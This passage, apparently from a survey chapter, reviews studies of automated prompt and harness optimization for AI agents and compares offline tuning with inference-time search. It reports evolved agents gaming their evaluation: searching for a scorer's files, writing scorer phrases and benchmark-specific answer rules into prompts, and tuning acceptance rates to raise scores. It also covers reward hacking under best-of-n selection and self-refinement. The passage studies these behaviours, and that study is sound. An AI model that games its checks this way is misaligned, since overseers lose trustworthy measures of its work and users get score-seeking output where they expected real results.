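GEPA's original pipelines had at most four modules. MAS-PromptBench (Bai and Shi, June 2026) also adapted GEPA to teams of agents, again tuning one agent at a time. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team on nine tasks in reasoning, coding and calling software tools.

| Organization | Untuned average | Tuned average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 49.9 | 54.1 | +4.2 |
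| Agents work separately, then vote | 58.3 | 57.8 | −0.5 |
| Each agent passes its output to the next | 58.4 | 58.9 | +0.5 |
| A coordinator hands out parts of the task | 56.2 | 57.8 | +1.6 |
| All agents exchange messages once, then combine their answers | 59.0 | 61.3 | +2.3 |

Every kind of team gained less than the single agent. Individual results ranged from a rise of 24 points to a fall of 16. The 24-point rise was on BFCL, a function-calling test where scores move in steps of 4 points. This implies about 25 test tasks, so the rise amounts to six more correct answers.

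The fall was on mathematics problems, where a voting team's score dropped from 76% to 60%. Bai and Shi suggest that uncoordinated changes to the agents' prompts may cancel out one another's gains. The tuned agents may also have started making the same mistakes. A single untuned agent scored 49% on these problems, so much of the team's 76% came from voting, which corrects errors only when the agents make different ones.

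Tuning helped more with coding (3.7 points on average) and tool use (4.3) than with reasoning (1.3). Code either passes its tests or fails them, and a function call has a fixed format, so a prompt can state exactly what an agent should do. As with MIPRO, gains were larger when agents had to write their messages in a strict format.

Larger teams were harder to tune. On HotpotQA and a set of programming problems, the average gain was 2.4 points with two agents and 0.6 with four, but tuning lowered the score by 0.9 points with eight agents and by 2.1 with ten. In the worst case, the HotpotQA score of a ten-agent team with a coordinator fell from 17% to 5%. The optimizer model could read each agent's records, but the evaluation covered only the team's final result, which is weak evidence about any one prompt in a team of ten. GEPA's original HotpotQA pipeline included comments on what each search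 had missed, but few teams of agents have a scorer that can give equivalent feedback on every agent.

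## Optimizers that edit the code around the model

A prompt optimizer can rewrite the query module's prompt so that it looks for what the first search missed, but it can't add a third search, which requires changing the control code. It also can't give an agent a new tool, shorten a tool's output before the model reads it, or check that a file exists before the agent declares its task done. These are all changes to the harness, which is everything around a fixed model that makes it an agent: prompts, tools, memory and control code.

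Since a harness is mostly a program, one way to search for a better one is to have a language model write it. In ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), which Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune published in 2025, a fixed "meta agent" writes a new agent as code. The search program tests the new agent and adds the result to an archive that the meta agent can draw on for its next attempt.

### Meta-Harness: a coding agent as the optimizer

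Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, used a coding agent as the optimizer model. Their choice was Claude Code running Opus 4.6, which can search through files, run commands and edit programs. A round of the search goes like this:

1. The coding agent looks through a folder that holds the code, the scores and the full run records of every earlier candidate.
2. It forms a view of what went wrong and writes a few new harnesses.
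3. The search program discards any harness that fails a basic compatibility check and runs the others on the search tasks.
4. The new code, scores and records go into the folder.

A typical run tests about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds. The coding agent decides which earlier candidates to read and whether to patch one or start afresh, whereas GEPA picks a parent by a fixed rule. On one benchmark the agent read a median of 82 files per round, about 40% of them earlier code and another 40% run records. Lee and colleagues estimate that testing one harness can produce 10 million tokens of records, while GEPA works from about 8,000 tokens per step.

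They tested whether the records matter by withholding them on a text-classification task. The median candidate scored 50.0% when the coding agent had full access, 34.6% when it had only code and scores, and 34.9% when it had code, scores and written summaries of the runs. The summaries evidently did not replace the records, though a different kind of summary might have.

The gains carried over to new data but varied in size. On three classification datasets, the chosen harness scored 48.6% on test questions, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one. Most of that lead came from one dataset, on predicting criminal charges. On nine datasets not used in the search, the lead was 2.9 points. For olympiad mathematics, the search produced a program that uses keywords to sort problems by subject, then looks up solved problems in a different way for each subject. Average accuracy over five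 models rose from 34.1% to 38.8%. Looking up solved problems with ordinary keyword search already reached 37.5%, which accounts for most of the gain.

### Six failed edits and one that worked

The search on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, shows how the coding agent used its access to earlier runs. It started from Terminus-KIRA, a strong hand-built harness that scored 64.4% in the search.

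The first candidate removed stray markers from the terminal output, added a prompt about cleaning up files, and scored 58.9%. The second changed how the agent confirms that a task is complete, kept the new prompt, and scored 57.8%. The coding agent noticed that both failed candidates included the new prompt, and inferred that the advice to clean up had led the task model to delete files it still needed. It restored the old prompt, kept only the repairs, and scored 63.3%. Three more attempts also fell short of the starting score.

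In the seventh round, the coding agent wrote that all six failures had altered the prompt, the completion steps or the processing of output, so this time it would only add something. Its new code runs one command before the task model starts, to list the available files, programming languages and memory, and puts the result in the first prompt. This saved the task model a few turns of exploring, and the new version was the best candidate of the run.

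This is a more careful search than Promptbreeder's. The coding agent compared two failed candidates, identified what they had in common and tested its guess. But the differences were only about five points, so noise could account for part of the pattern.

The final harness scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA. With the weaker Haiku 4.5, the scores were 37.6% and 33.7%. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for the harness and to score it, arguing that the benchmark is too small to split and that other teams tune on it too. They checked the code for details copied from particular tasks, both by reading it and with an automated search. That check can find memorized answers, but the chosen harness may still have beaten the other candidates by luck, and luck could easily explain its 1.7-point lead with Opus 4.6.

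### HyperAgents: the improvement procedure becomes editable

In Meta-Harness, people still choose the coding agent and write its instructions. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this work. Its system, HyperAgents, puts two agents in a single program. The task agent solves the tasks, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. The meta agent starts with only the instruction to modify any part of the codebase.

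In each round, the search picks a parent from an archive, the parent's meta agent produces a changed copy of the whole program, and the copy runs on the tasks. If the copy works at all, it joins the archive, even with a low score. The weight for picking a parent is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where s is the program's score, m is the average of the three best scores so far, and n is the number of working copies the program has already produced. Suppose m is 0.60. A program that scores 0.60 and has four copies gets a weight of 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. One that scores 0.50 and has none gets 0.27, so the search is more likely to try the weaker program next.

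Zhang and colleagues ran the search five times for 100 rounds on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and writing the reward function that trains a simulated robot. The figures are median test scores.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Meta agent stays fixed, as in ADAS | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
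| Earlier system, adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| HyperAgents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting program scored 0.0 on paper decisions because it didn't produce answers in the required format. Random guesses in the right format would have scored far higher, so much of the rise to 0.710 came from learning the format. Even so, the version with a fixed meta agent typically failed to learn it in 100 rounds. The lead over the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant.

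A second experiment tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving agents on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues moved them to a new task, grading olympiad proofs, and froze them. In 50 rounds, the transferred meta agents produced graders with a median score of 0.630, while the original meta agent's graders scored 0.0. This is stronger evidence than exists for Promptbreeder's mutation prompts, which nobody tried on a second task. But the starting score was again 0.0 because of the format. When both searches could keep editing their meta agents for 200 rounds, the search that started from the transferred agents finished at 0.640 and the other at 0.610, not a significant difference.

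Without being told to, the meta agents wrote code to track scores from round to round and created a memory file for conclusions and plans. One entry records that a version had accepted 94% of papers and scored only 52%, and a later entry sets a target of 62–64% accuracy. The meta agent kept that target in its own notes and then rewrote the task agent's prompt to aim for about 40% acceptances and to reject borderline papers. This rule is reasonable for predicting past decisions, but it would be a poor way to judge a paper.

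The scorer, the tasks, the model and the number of rounds stay outside the editable program. Zhang and colleagues say this is partly to prevent evaluation gaming. In a side experiment, they also let the meta agents edit the rule for picking parents, starting from random choice. The meta agents replaced it with formulas much like the one ProTeGi uses to choose which prompt to test. The average test score was 0.491, between random choice (0.428) and the handwritten rule (0.532), but none of these differences was significant.

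### Sixteen evolved agents

Each method's inventors reported these results. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Beneath the Surface*, November 2026) ran four methods under common conditions with GPT-5.4. HyperAgents and AHE mainly re-engineer the agent's implementation, while A-Evolve and GEPA mainly distil lessons from past runs. Each method worked on two harnesses. It could edit the source code of MiniSWE, but only the outer layer of Codex: prompts, written skills, settings and the code that launches the agent. The version of GEPA they ran was adapted so that it could edit code where the harness allowed it.

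The benchmarks were Terminal-Bench 2 and τ³-Banking, a set of 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. Each method had 20 rounds, and the researchers then ran the original agent and the chosen one eight times on every task. In the table, the first figure is the change in average success, in percentage points, on the benchmark used for tuning. The second is the change on a different benchmark, which had other customer-service tasks for the banking agents and long programming tasks for the Terminal-Bench agents.

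| Tuned on | Harness | AHE | HyperAgents | A-Evolve | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | MiniSWE | +5.4 / +2.7 | +5.2 / +0.8 | −1.2 / +1.4 | +0.8 / +2.6 |
| Banking | Codex | +5.9 / −1.7 | +6.6 / +0.3 | −2.2 / −2.0 | −0.8 / −1.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | MiniSWE | +4.4 / −2.3 | +1.8 / −2.1 | +2.1 / −0.2 | +2.7 / −1.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Codex | +2.1 / −0.1 | +2.7 / +3.1 | −2.0 / −2.1 | −1.8 / +1.4 |

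Average success rose in 11 of the 16 cases, including all eight for AHE and HyperAgents. GEPA's four changes, the largest of which was 2.7 points, are hard to distinguish from zero. Success rates varied by two to five points between passes, so the difference between two eight-pass averages has a standard error of roughly 1.4 to 2.2 points. GEPA's searches were also the most expensive, at $1,600 to $2,400 each, compared with $700 to $1,200 for HyperAgents. Each combination had only one search, so the table can't show how much results would vary between searches.

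Only five of the 11 agents that improved on their own benchmark also improved on the other one. Among the Terminal-Bench agents, GEPA improved MiniSWE on Terminal-Bench but made it worse on the programming tasks, and the reverse happened with Codex. This is about what one would expect if most of the changes were noise.

The transfer results change if we count the tasks an agent solves at least once in eight attempts. By that measure, seven of the eight banking agents did worse on the other customer-service tasks, and seven of the eight Terminal-Bench agents did better on the programming tasks. An agent can solve some tasks more reliably while no longer solving others that it used to solve occasionally.

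All 16 agents also gained some tasks and lost others on their own benchmark. HyperAgents with MiniSWE raised average success on the banking tasks by 5.2 points and solved 13 tasks that the original agent had never solved, but it never solved 10 that the original had. Some of this turnover would occur even if the agent had not changed. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, so if the same agent makes two sets of eight attempts, only one set will include a success about half the time. The study does not compare two sets of attempts by the same agent.

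Other score changes are too large for that explanation. With GEPA's edits, Codex went from 0 to 7 successes out of 8 on a database-recovery task, because it now copied the log before inspecting it and no longer destroyed the evidence. On a graphics task, Codex fell from 6 successes to 1 because it began submitting a program that relied on another file in its workspace. The program worked locally but failed in the sealed environment where the scorer ran it.

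To find out what the edits contributed, Wang and colleagues took two groups of changes from each of eight evolved agents and added each group separately to the original agent. Fifteen of the 16 groups did better than a generic reminder to use the tools and check the result. This contrasts with Melcer and colleagues' finding that prompts tuned on wrong labels did about as well, and is reasonable evidence that edits to an agent can contain something more specific than good general advice. However, eight of the 11 improved agents cost more per run, and some of a harness's gain may come from extra computation.

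### When new tasks arrive

Developers tune their products again after the products change. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, July 2026) tested this repeated tuning on hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each optimizer had 200 rollouts to improve an agent running GPT-5.5 on 12 tasks. The researchers then added 10 new tasks, tested the agent on all 22 without further changes, and gave each optimizer another 200 rollouts on the full set.

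All three authors work for RELAI.ai, which sells RELAI-VCL, the method that ranked first at every stage. They have published the agents from all three methods, so others can check the results.

| Optimizer | First 12 tasks | All 22 tasks, before re-tuning | All 22 tasks, after re-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
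| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

GEPA's prompt explains better than the scores do why the tuned agent did worse than the untuned one. GEPA could edit only the prompt, because a version that could also edit code never produced a working candidate. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, and much of the new text was lessons for three named tasks. The lesson for a web-server task includes the error from an earlier failure and the folder where the missing page should go. Such notes are useless on a task about DNA assembly. After re-tuning, the prompt had 195 lines and lessons for two more tasks. One of the new lessons lists the phrases that the scorer looks for in a statistics program's output.

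Meta-Harness edited the code but not the prompt. Its first accepted change improved how the harness detected that a command had finished and how it handled malformed tool calls. These repairs aren't specific to any task, so they could help on all of them.

Each agent attempted each task only twice, so GEPA's first gain was only 2 successes in 24 runs, and its later shortfall against the untuned agent was 1 in 44. The differences are clearer on the new tasks alone. If the runs on the first 12 tasks count toward both scores, as the published figures imply, GEPA succeeded in 7 of 20 runs on the new tasks and the untuned agent in 10. RELAI-VCL, the paper's own method, had not been tuned on these tasks and succeeded in 13, one fewer than Meta-Harness.

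Meta-Harness later fell to 59.1% because the study evaluated a candidate from its second round, even though every candidate in that round had scored worse than the existing agent. Keeping the old agent unless a new one beat it would have preserved the 68.2%.

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi credit RELAI-VCL's success to a rule that rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do. But in the other study, Wang and colleagues applied a rule of this kind to 16 sets of four saved agents, and it kept the best agent in only 6 sets, while the methods' own rules kept it in 15. The comparison favors the methods' own rules because most of them keep every agent that runs properly. Still, it shows that a strict rule based on a few noisy runs can discard a good agent.

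Chen (2026) reports a much more favorable result in *Beyond Weight Updates*, after using GEPA to tune prompts, tools, skills and examples for three kinds of work. Success rose from 31% to 48% on software repairs, from 28% to 51% on office tasks and from 35% to 46% on command-line tasks. Tuning for one kind of work changed success on the other two by no more than a percentage point. It is unclear whether the test tasks were separate from those used in the search.

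### What repeated re-tuning adds

GEPA's results in the two-phase study are a small example of a steering loop. The frozen agent did not adapt to the new tasks and did worse than the untuned one. When the researchers included those tasks in the score and ran the optimizer again, success rose from 54.5% to 72.7%. The continuing process can track a metric closely even if the frozen agent doesn't track it at all, which is one reason to think the agent might be the whole loop.

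The newer loops also keep more information between rounds. OPRO retains 20 instructions and their scores, while Meta-Harness keeps every run record. In the tenth round of Meta-Harness's search on Terminal-Bench 2, the coding agent used a lesson from a separate, earlier search. HyperAgents' meta agents reuse their record-keeping methods on new tasks. Information about how to raise scores can therefore build up in the loop over many rounds, even if each agent it releases has no information about scoring.

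Re-tuning doesn't guarantee steady progress. Wang and colleagues gave 16 evolved agents to the same optimizer and measured how much their descendants improved. The highest-scoring agent did not lead to the largest average improvement in any of the four groups. A team that always re-tunes its current best version may be passing over another version that would improve more.

Wang and colleagues used their findings to design a fifth method, which raised average success by 3.5 to 7.9 points and beat the other four in every setting. They designed it after studying runs on these same two benchmarks, so its lead probably comes partly from an extra round of tuning by the researchers themselves.

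### Does more freedom to edit bring the metric in as a goal?

There are reasons to expect that it would. Code can make an agent retry until a check passes, which amounts to a run-time search for an output that passes the check. In Hubinger and colleagues' model, this makes a learned search easy to build, and such a search has many uses across tasks as varied as those in Terminal-Bench. An optimizer that can add tools can also give the agent access to more of its environment, possibly including the scorer's files.

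The evolved agents contain code and instructions about scorers. AHE's agent for Terminal-Bench 2 has an instruction to "spend the first 1-2 commands locating the real acceptance path", meaning the visible tests the work has to pass. It also has a guard that interrupts a submission if the agent hasn't read those tests or if a check is still failing, but the guard warns only once and the agent can then submit anyway. Adding only the instructions to the original agent raised its success rate from 65.9% to 67.7%, and adding only the guard raised it to 69.1%. HyperAgents' version for Codex has similar instructions, and RELAI-VCL's agent searches for the scorer's files and works out what a checker is likely to request.

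This is closer to score-seeking than anything in the tuned prompts for HotpotQA, because the agent looks up how the current task will be scored and works toward that. A careful programmer uses a test suite the same way. Trying to score well and trying to do the task correctly lead to different behavior only when the tests are wrong or incomplete, and neither study changed the tests to see which the agent was doing.

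GEPA, the optimizer with the least freedom, showed the clearest overfitting. It could edit only the prompt and filled it with notes on particular tasks, while Meta-Harness could rewrite the code and made general repairs. The freedom to edit code may not fully explain the difference, because Meta-Harness also used a full coding agent to propose changes, while GEPA used plain model calls. Lee and colleagues suggest that coding models tend to write general procedures, and that hard-coded answers are easy to spot in a program. A prompt is just as easy to read, but GEPA prompts its optimizer model to record specialized facts, which encourages task-specific notes.

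The scorer may be the most important part of the system to protect from the optimizer's edits. Meta-Harness and HyperAgents both prevent changes to it, as did all four methods in *Beneath the Surface*. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) begins to relax this restriction. Its system edits harnesses and solves tasks in one set of actions, and it can also repair the harness used for evaluation. A repair may make a faulty score more accurate, but the same permission would allow an edit that only raises the score.

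## Tuning in advance compared with searching on each new task

Most of the experiments so far used offline tuning, in which the optimizer runs before deployment and the pipeline does not change afterward. Inference-time search runs a similar loop while the system works on a live task, to improve the answer to that task alone. It needs a scorer for every task, while offline tuning needs one only until the pipeline goes into use.

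### What each arrangement costs

Best-of-n is the simplest kind of inference-time search. The model answers the same question n times, and the system returns the answer that a scorer rates highest. In repeated revision, the model gets its answer back with criticism or test results and tries again. An evolutionary search keeps many attempts at one problem and varies the better ones, much as Promptbreeder does with prompts.

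Offline tuning requires many runs, but only once. GEPA used 6,871 rollouts to tune the HotpotQA pipeline with Qwen3 8B, and the tuned pipeline then ran once per question. Best-of-16 needs no preparation but adds 15 runs to every question, so after 459 questions its extra runs outnumber GEPA's tuning rollouts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues make a similar case for tuning prompts, in which a developer uses a strong model once to improve a weak model's prompt and then runs the weak model cheaply.

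Searching on each new task requires a scorer, which can be a bigger obstacle than the cost. A question a user has just typed has no answer key like HotpotQA's, so best-of-n has to rely on a substitute such as a model judge. Programming tasks are easier to score because a test suite may already exist and a program's speed can be measured. GEPA's website recommends searching on the problem itself for users who want answers, and a tuned, reusable pipeline for users who want a system.

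### Changing the scorer after deployment

The answer module from the earlier example always has the right fact, and gives it as a bare phrase 80% of the time and as a full sentence otherwise. The first scorer accepts only bare phrases. After deployment, the company switches to a scorer that accepts only full sentences, without retuning anything.

| System | Accepted by the old scorer | Accepted by the new scorer |
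|---|---|---|
| Untuned prompt, one answer | 80% | 20% |
| Tuned prompt, one answer | 100% | 0% |
| Untuned prompt, best of 16 | almost 100% | 97% |
| Tuned prompt, best of 16 | 100% | 0% |

Best-of-16 with the untuned prompt adapts to the new scorer at once. The model still writes the same mixture of drafts, but the system now picks a sentence whenever the 16 include one. With the frozen prompt, the model keeps writing bare phrases, which the scorer rejects.

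In the last row, best-of-n cannot recover the sentences that tuning removed, because it chooses only among answers that the model writes. Even if the tuned prompt still produced such a sentence 1% of the time, 16 drafts would include one only 15% of the time.

Adapting immediately to a new scorer is also risky. If the scorer wrongly accepts any answer that names a Wikipedia article, best-of-16 will start favoring such answers, while the frozen pipeline will keep answering as before.

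### Searching for a single solution

TextGrad can revise an answer using the same kind of written criticism it uses to revise prompts. On LeetCode Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, GPT-4o solved 23% in one attempt and 36% when TextGrad revised the code up to five times. Reflexion, an earlier method in which the model reflects on failed tests, reached 31%. TextGrad had the results of a few local tests while revising the code, but the final score was based on LeetCode's hidden tests. The critic's prompt included a warning that passing the local tests was not enough because harder ones would follow.

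Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried TextGrad on multiple-choice science questions, where the critic had neither tests nor an answer key. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51% to 55% on GPQA, and from 91.2% to 95.1% on a set of college physics questions. TextGrad revised each answer three times and took a majority vote over all the versions. The baseline used a single answer, so voting may account for part of the gain.

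GEPA's developers ran their optimizer directly on the tasks they wanted solved, which were to write kernels for an AMD processor. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a specialized chip. They scored each kernel by the share of the chip's vector-processing capacity it used.

| Method, all with GPT-4o | Mean utilization |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 revisions per kernel | 4.25% |
| The same, with passages from technical manuals | 16.33% |
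| The same, with manuals and MIPROv2 | 19.03% |
| Up to 10 revisions, with one prompt from GEPA | 26.85% |
| GEPA's best kernel for each task | 30.52% |

The single prompt achieved 86% of the improvement that the full search made over plain revision. Most of what GEPA learned therefore seems to have been general knowledge about the chip, which could be put in one prompt and reused across tasks. But the prompt came from a search on these same tasks, so its score is not a held-out result. GEPA's feedback function also looked up relevant passages in the manuals when a kernel failed, and the full search had a larger budget than the plain revisions. The developers call these results preliminary.

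AlphaEvolve works on one problem at a time and outputs the evolved program. *optimize_anything* (2026) presents a system that can search on a single problem, on a batch of related problems, or for a solution that also works on new inputs. In single-problem mode, it beat AlphaEvolve's reported result for packing circles into a square. In batch mode, 87% of the CUDA kernels it produced were at least as fast as PyTorch's standard versions. Overfitting is not a concern when the user wants only a particular kernel or packing, as long as the scorer measures what the user cares about.

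### A comparison with equal budgets

A tuned harness can look impressive beside a single attempt by the original agent, even if spending the same computation on extra attempts would have helped more. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested this in July 2026 by giving four methods the same budget of five rounds per task:

1. Parallel sampling makes five separate attempts and picks one.
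2. Sequential refinement revises the solution, with a summary of the previous attempt each time.
3. Harness evolution uses results from all the tasks to improve one shared harness. The method was AHE, without its step of looking for existing harnesses elsewhere.
4. Harness scaling revises the harness separately for each task.

The first, second and fourth are inference-time search, and the third is offline tuning. The benchmark was Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the 89 command-line tasks. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with two runs of each. Without tests, the agent judged its own attempts or returned the last one. With tests, it learned whether each attempt had passed, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

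| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness scaling (one task) | 71.8 | 85.6 |
| Harness evolution (all tasks) | 67.4 | 79.0 |

Harness evolution came last among the four methods in both columns. Most of its apparent gain with tests came from having five chances, since the best evolved harness solved only 69.7% of tasks when run once on each. Without tests, evolution lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%.

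The second column overstates the gains from inference-time search, because the same tests both pick the answer and score it. A user without such tests would get the gains in the first column, which are at most about four points.

The fairest test of offline tuning is on new tasks. Wang and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 tasks, used 10 to choose the best version, and tested it on the other 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after tuning, so the study found no benefit that would justify it. With so few test tasks, however, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points. The search was also short, with five rounds compared with 20 in Meta-Harness and in *Beneath the Surface*.

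### Revising the harness during a game

Wang and colleagues then tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games in which an agent must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares how many actions the agent and a human need. Each agent could take up to 2,000 actions per game. One version kept a fixed harness and refined its play, a second could also update its memory, and a third could rewrite its memory, skills, tools and control code at any time. The table shows average scores over 25 public games.

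| Model | Fixed harness | Memory only | Whole harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

The agents wrote tools to compare successive screens and to mark routes. On one game, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 11.8 with the fixed harness and 100 with the editable one. On five longer games and simulators from EdgeBench, with 12 hours for each, harness scaling raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

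Wang and colleagues attribute the difference from Terminal-Bench to unfamiliar rules, frequent feedback and more room for improvement. The room for improvement depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 5.0, the version that updates only its memory reportedly got perfect scores on all 25 games.

These results support editing the harness, but they are not evidence for tuning it offline, because each agent revised its harness while playing the game on which it was scored. The study did not test whether tools written for one game would help in another.

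### Where a tuned harness's gain comes from

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) splits the gain from offline tuning into three parts. S is the score on the search tasks, H₀ is the original harness and H is the evolved one. The method also needs H₀-scaled, which is H₀ with as much computation per task as H uses, and H-neutral, which is H without any rules that exploit peculiarities of the benchmark.

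Test-time scaling: T = S(H₀-scaled) − S(H₀)

Overfitting: O = S(H) − S(H-neutral)

Remainder: G = S(H-neutral) − S(H₀-scaled)

The three parts add up to the total gain, S(H) − S(H₀). An analysis agent builds both altered versions, and a person reviews its choices.

An evolved harness for Qwen3-4B solved 13 more of 48 software repairs than the original harness. Three of the 13 came from warning the model against large patches, using thresholds fitted to the search tasks. Three came from extra computation, since the evolved harness made 1.44 times as many model calls. The other seven came from changes that could help on any repair, such as telling the model when an edit had not altered any file.

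Ding and colleagues studied 25 combinations of model, benchmark and tuning method, and found statistically significant gains in 21. On average, 54% of the gain came from overfitting, 14% from test-time scaling, and 32% from neither. Overfitting dominated on LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one of the options is that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved, and this is always the right answer. Meta-Harness, SkillOpt and AHE all found the pattern. In the AHE run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a rule for choosing that option into its own prompt, and the rule accounted for the entire 48.6-point gain.

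Testing on held-out questions does not reveal this rule, because the test set has the same flaw. With one evolved harness, Qwen3.5-0.8B correctly answered all 53 test questions with the special option but only 22 of the other 71. Choosing the harness by validation score added only 0.8 points on average on LiveMath, compared with 8.5 on the software repairs.

On ALFWorld, a simulated household, the evolved harness for the same small model was a 503-line program that never called the model. It succeeded in every game used during the search and in 93.3% of the held-out games. The program contains a list of likely places for each object, which Ding and colleagues count as overfitting. They are right if the task is household planning in general, but the program would probably be good enough for someone who only needed an agent for this simulator.

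The remainder G is only an upper limit on lasting improvement, since the analysis may miss some overfitting. In two of the software-repair settings, the analysis assigned all of the gain to G, but the evolved harness did worse than the original on new repairs. Most of the task models were also small, and the much stronger Opus 4.8 wrote their harnesses, so it may have been unusually likely to write the solution into the code.

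Extra computation mattered most on CREATE, a test that rewards giving many different creative answers. One evolved harness made 20 model calls per task. Another, produced by AHE, counted the answers and made the model continue if there were fewer than five. In both cases, offline tuning added a form of inference-time search to the pipeline. The second harness also works like Demski's thermostat, using the number of answers as a proxy for the metric.

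### How far best-of-n can move a model

When a system optimizes against a faulty scorer, it helps to know how far its behavior can drift from that of the original model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the answers the new system gives and averages the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. For best-of-n, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that

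KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

If an answer scores higher than a share u of the model's answers, best-of-n returns it only when the other n − 1 drafts score lower, so the answer is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as in a single draft. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n returns gives the formula, log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, the limit is about 1.84 nats (using natural logarithms).

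Earlier papers treated the formula as exact. It is nearly exact when every possible answer is rare, but too high when a few answers are common. If a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, however large n is. The answer module often repeats answers, so best-of-16 would probably produce a divergence much smaller than 1.84.

Best-of-16 also cannot make any answer more than 16 times as likely. If the model produces some exploit once in 1,000 answers, best-of-16 will return it at most 1.6% of the time.

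A prompt has no comparable limit. One sentence describing the exploit could make the model use it nearly every time, a divergence of about log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares metric gaming through weights, selection and prompts, and points out that capping a prompt's length does not usefully limit the change in behavior. A short instruction can change behavior far more than a long one. When a system uses both a tuned prompt and best-of-n, the bound applies only to the best-of-n step. The prompt may first make an exploit common, and selection then makes it more common still.

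### Why distance is a weak safeguard

Limiting divergence also limits how much the scorer's errors can grow. Wahi shows that the average gap between score and true quality can change by at most M√(KL/2), where M is the range of the scorer's errors, from the worst underrating to the worst overrating. With M = 1, the bound for best-of-16 is 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the guarantee is nearly useless. For best-of-2 it is 0.31.

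It also matters which answers the scorer gets wrong. In an example from Wahi, three answers are equally likely and all worthless, but the scorer gives one of them full marks. A method that moves the model 0.013 nats toward that answer ends up with a larger gap between score and quality than one that moves it 0.280 nats away.

A second example has five possible answers. The most common one is worthless, the third most common is good, and the two rarest are poor. Wahi works out the results for two faulty scorers, using best-of-n and a mathematical stand-in for a prompt with a limited effect. The table gives true quality from 0 to 1. The figures for best of 8 and best of 16 are calculated from Wahi's probabilities.

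| Scorer's mistake | Original model | Best of 8 | Best of 16 | Best of 4,096 | Limited prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates the two rarest answers | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Overrates the most common answer | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

With the first scorer, a small search helps but a large one does harm, because finding the rare answers takes many drafts. The limited prompt never produces those answers. With the second scorer, both methods do badly almost immediately. The numbers are invented, and real prompts may not behave like the stand-in, but the example shows that neither method is always safer than the other.

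### Metric gaming without changing weights

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to an auction, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, the highest-scoring answer is often one that the scorer has overrated, and sampling more answers gives more chances of finding one like this.

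They proved that, under fairly general conditions, average true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. It may only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Wahi points out that a scorer that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because the ranking stays correct.

To observe the effect, Khalaf and colleagues treated a larger reward model's scores as true quality and trained small reward models to imitate them, in some runs with a quarter of the training labels wrong. They had 12,600 answers from a small language model for each of 800 prompts. In some of these runs, the small reward model's score kept rising with n while true quality peaked and then fell. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell. Its remedy is to judge uncertain answers pessimistically, which kept accuracy improving as n grew.

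Khalaf and colleagues propose either finding the turning point and stopping there, or choosing among the drafts at random with better odds for higher scores. Both methods need a sample of true scores to set the right level. A team that changes its scorer after deployment would have to repeat this step, so inference-time search still requires preparation.

Gaming can also arise in repeated revision. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model both judge and revise college application essays, starting with 23 written by humans. In each of five rounds, the model scored the essay and gave advice as judge, then rewrote it as author. Three people scored every version by the same rubric. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller. Human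 and model scores both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

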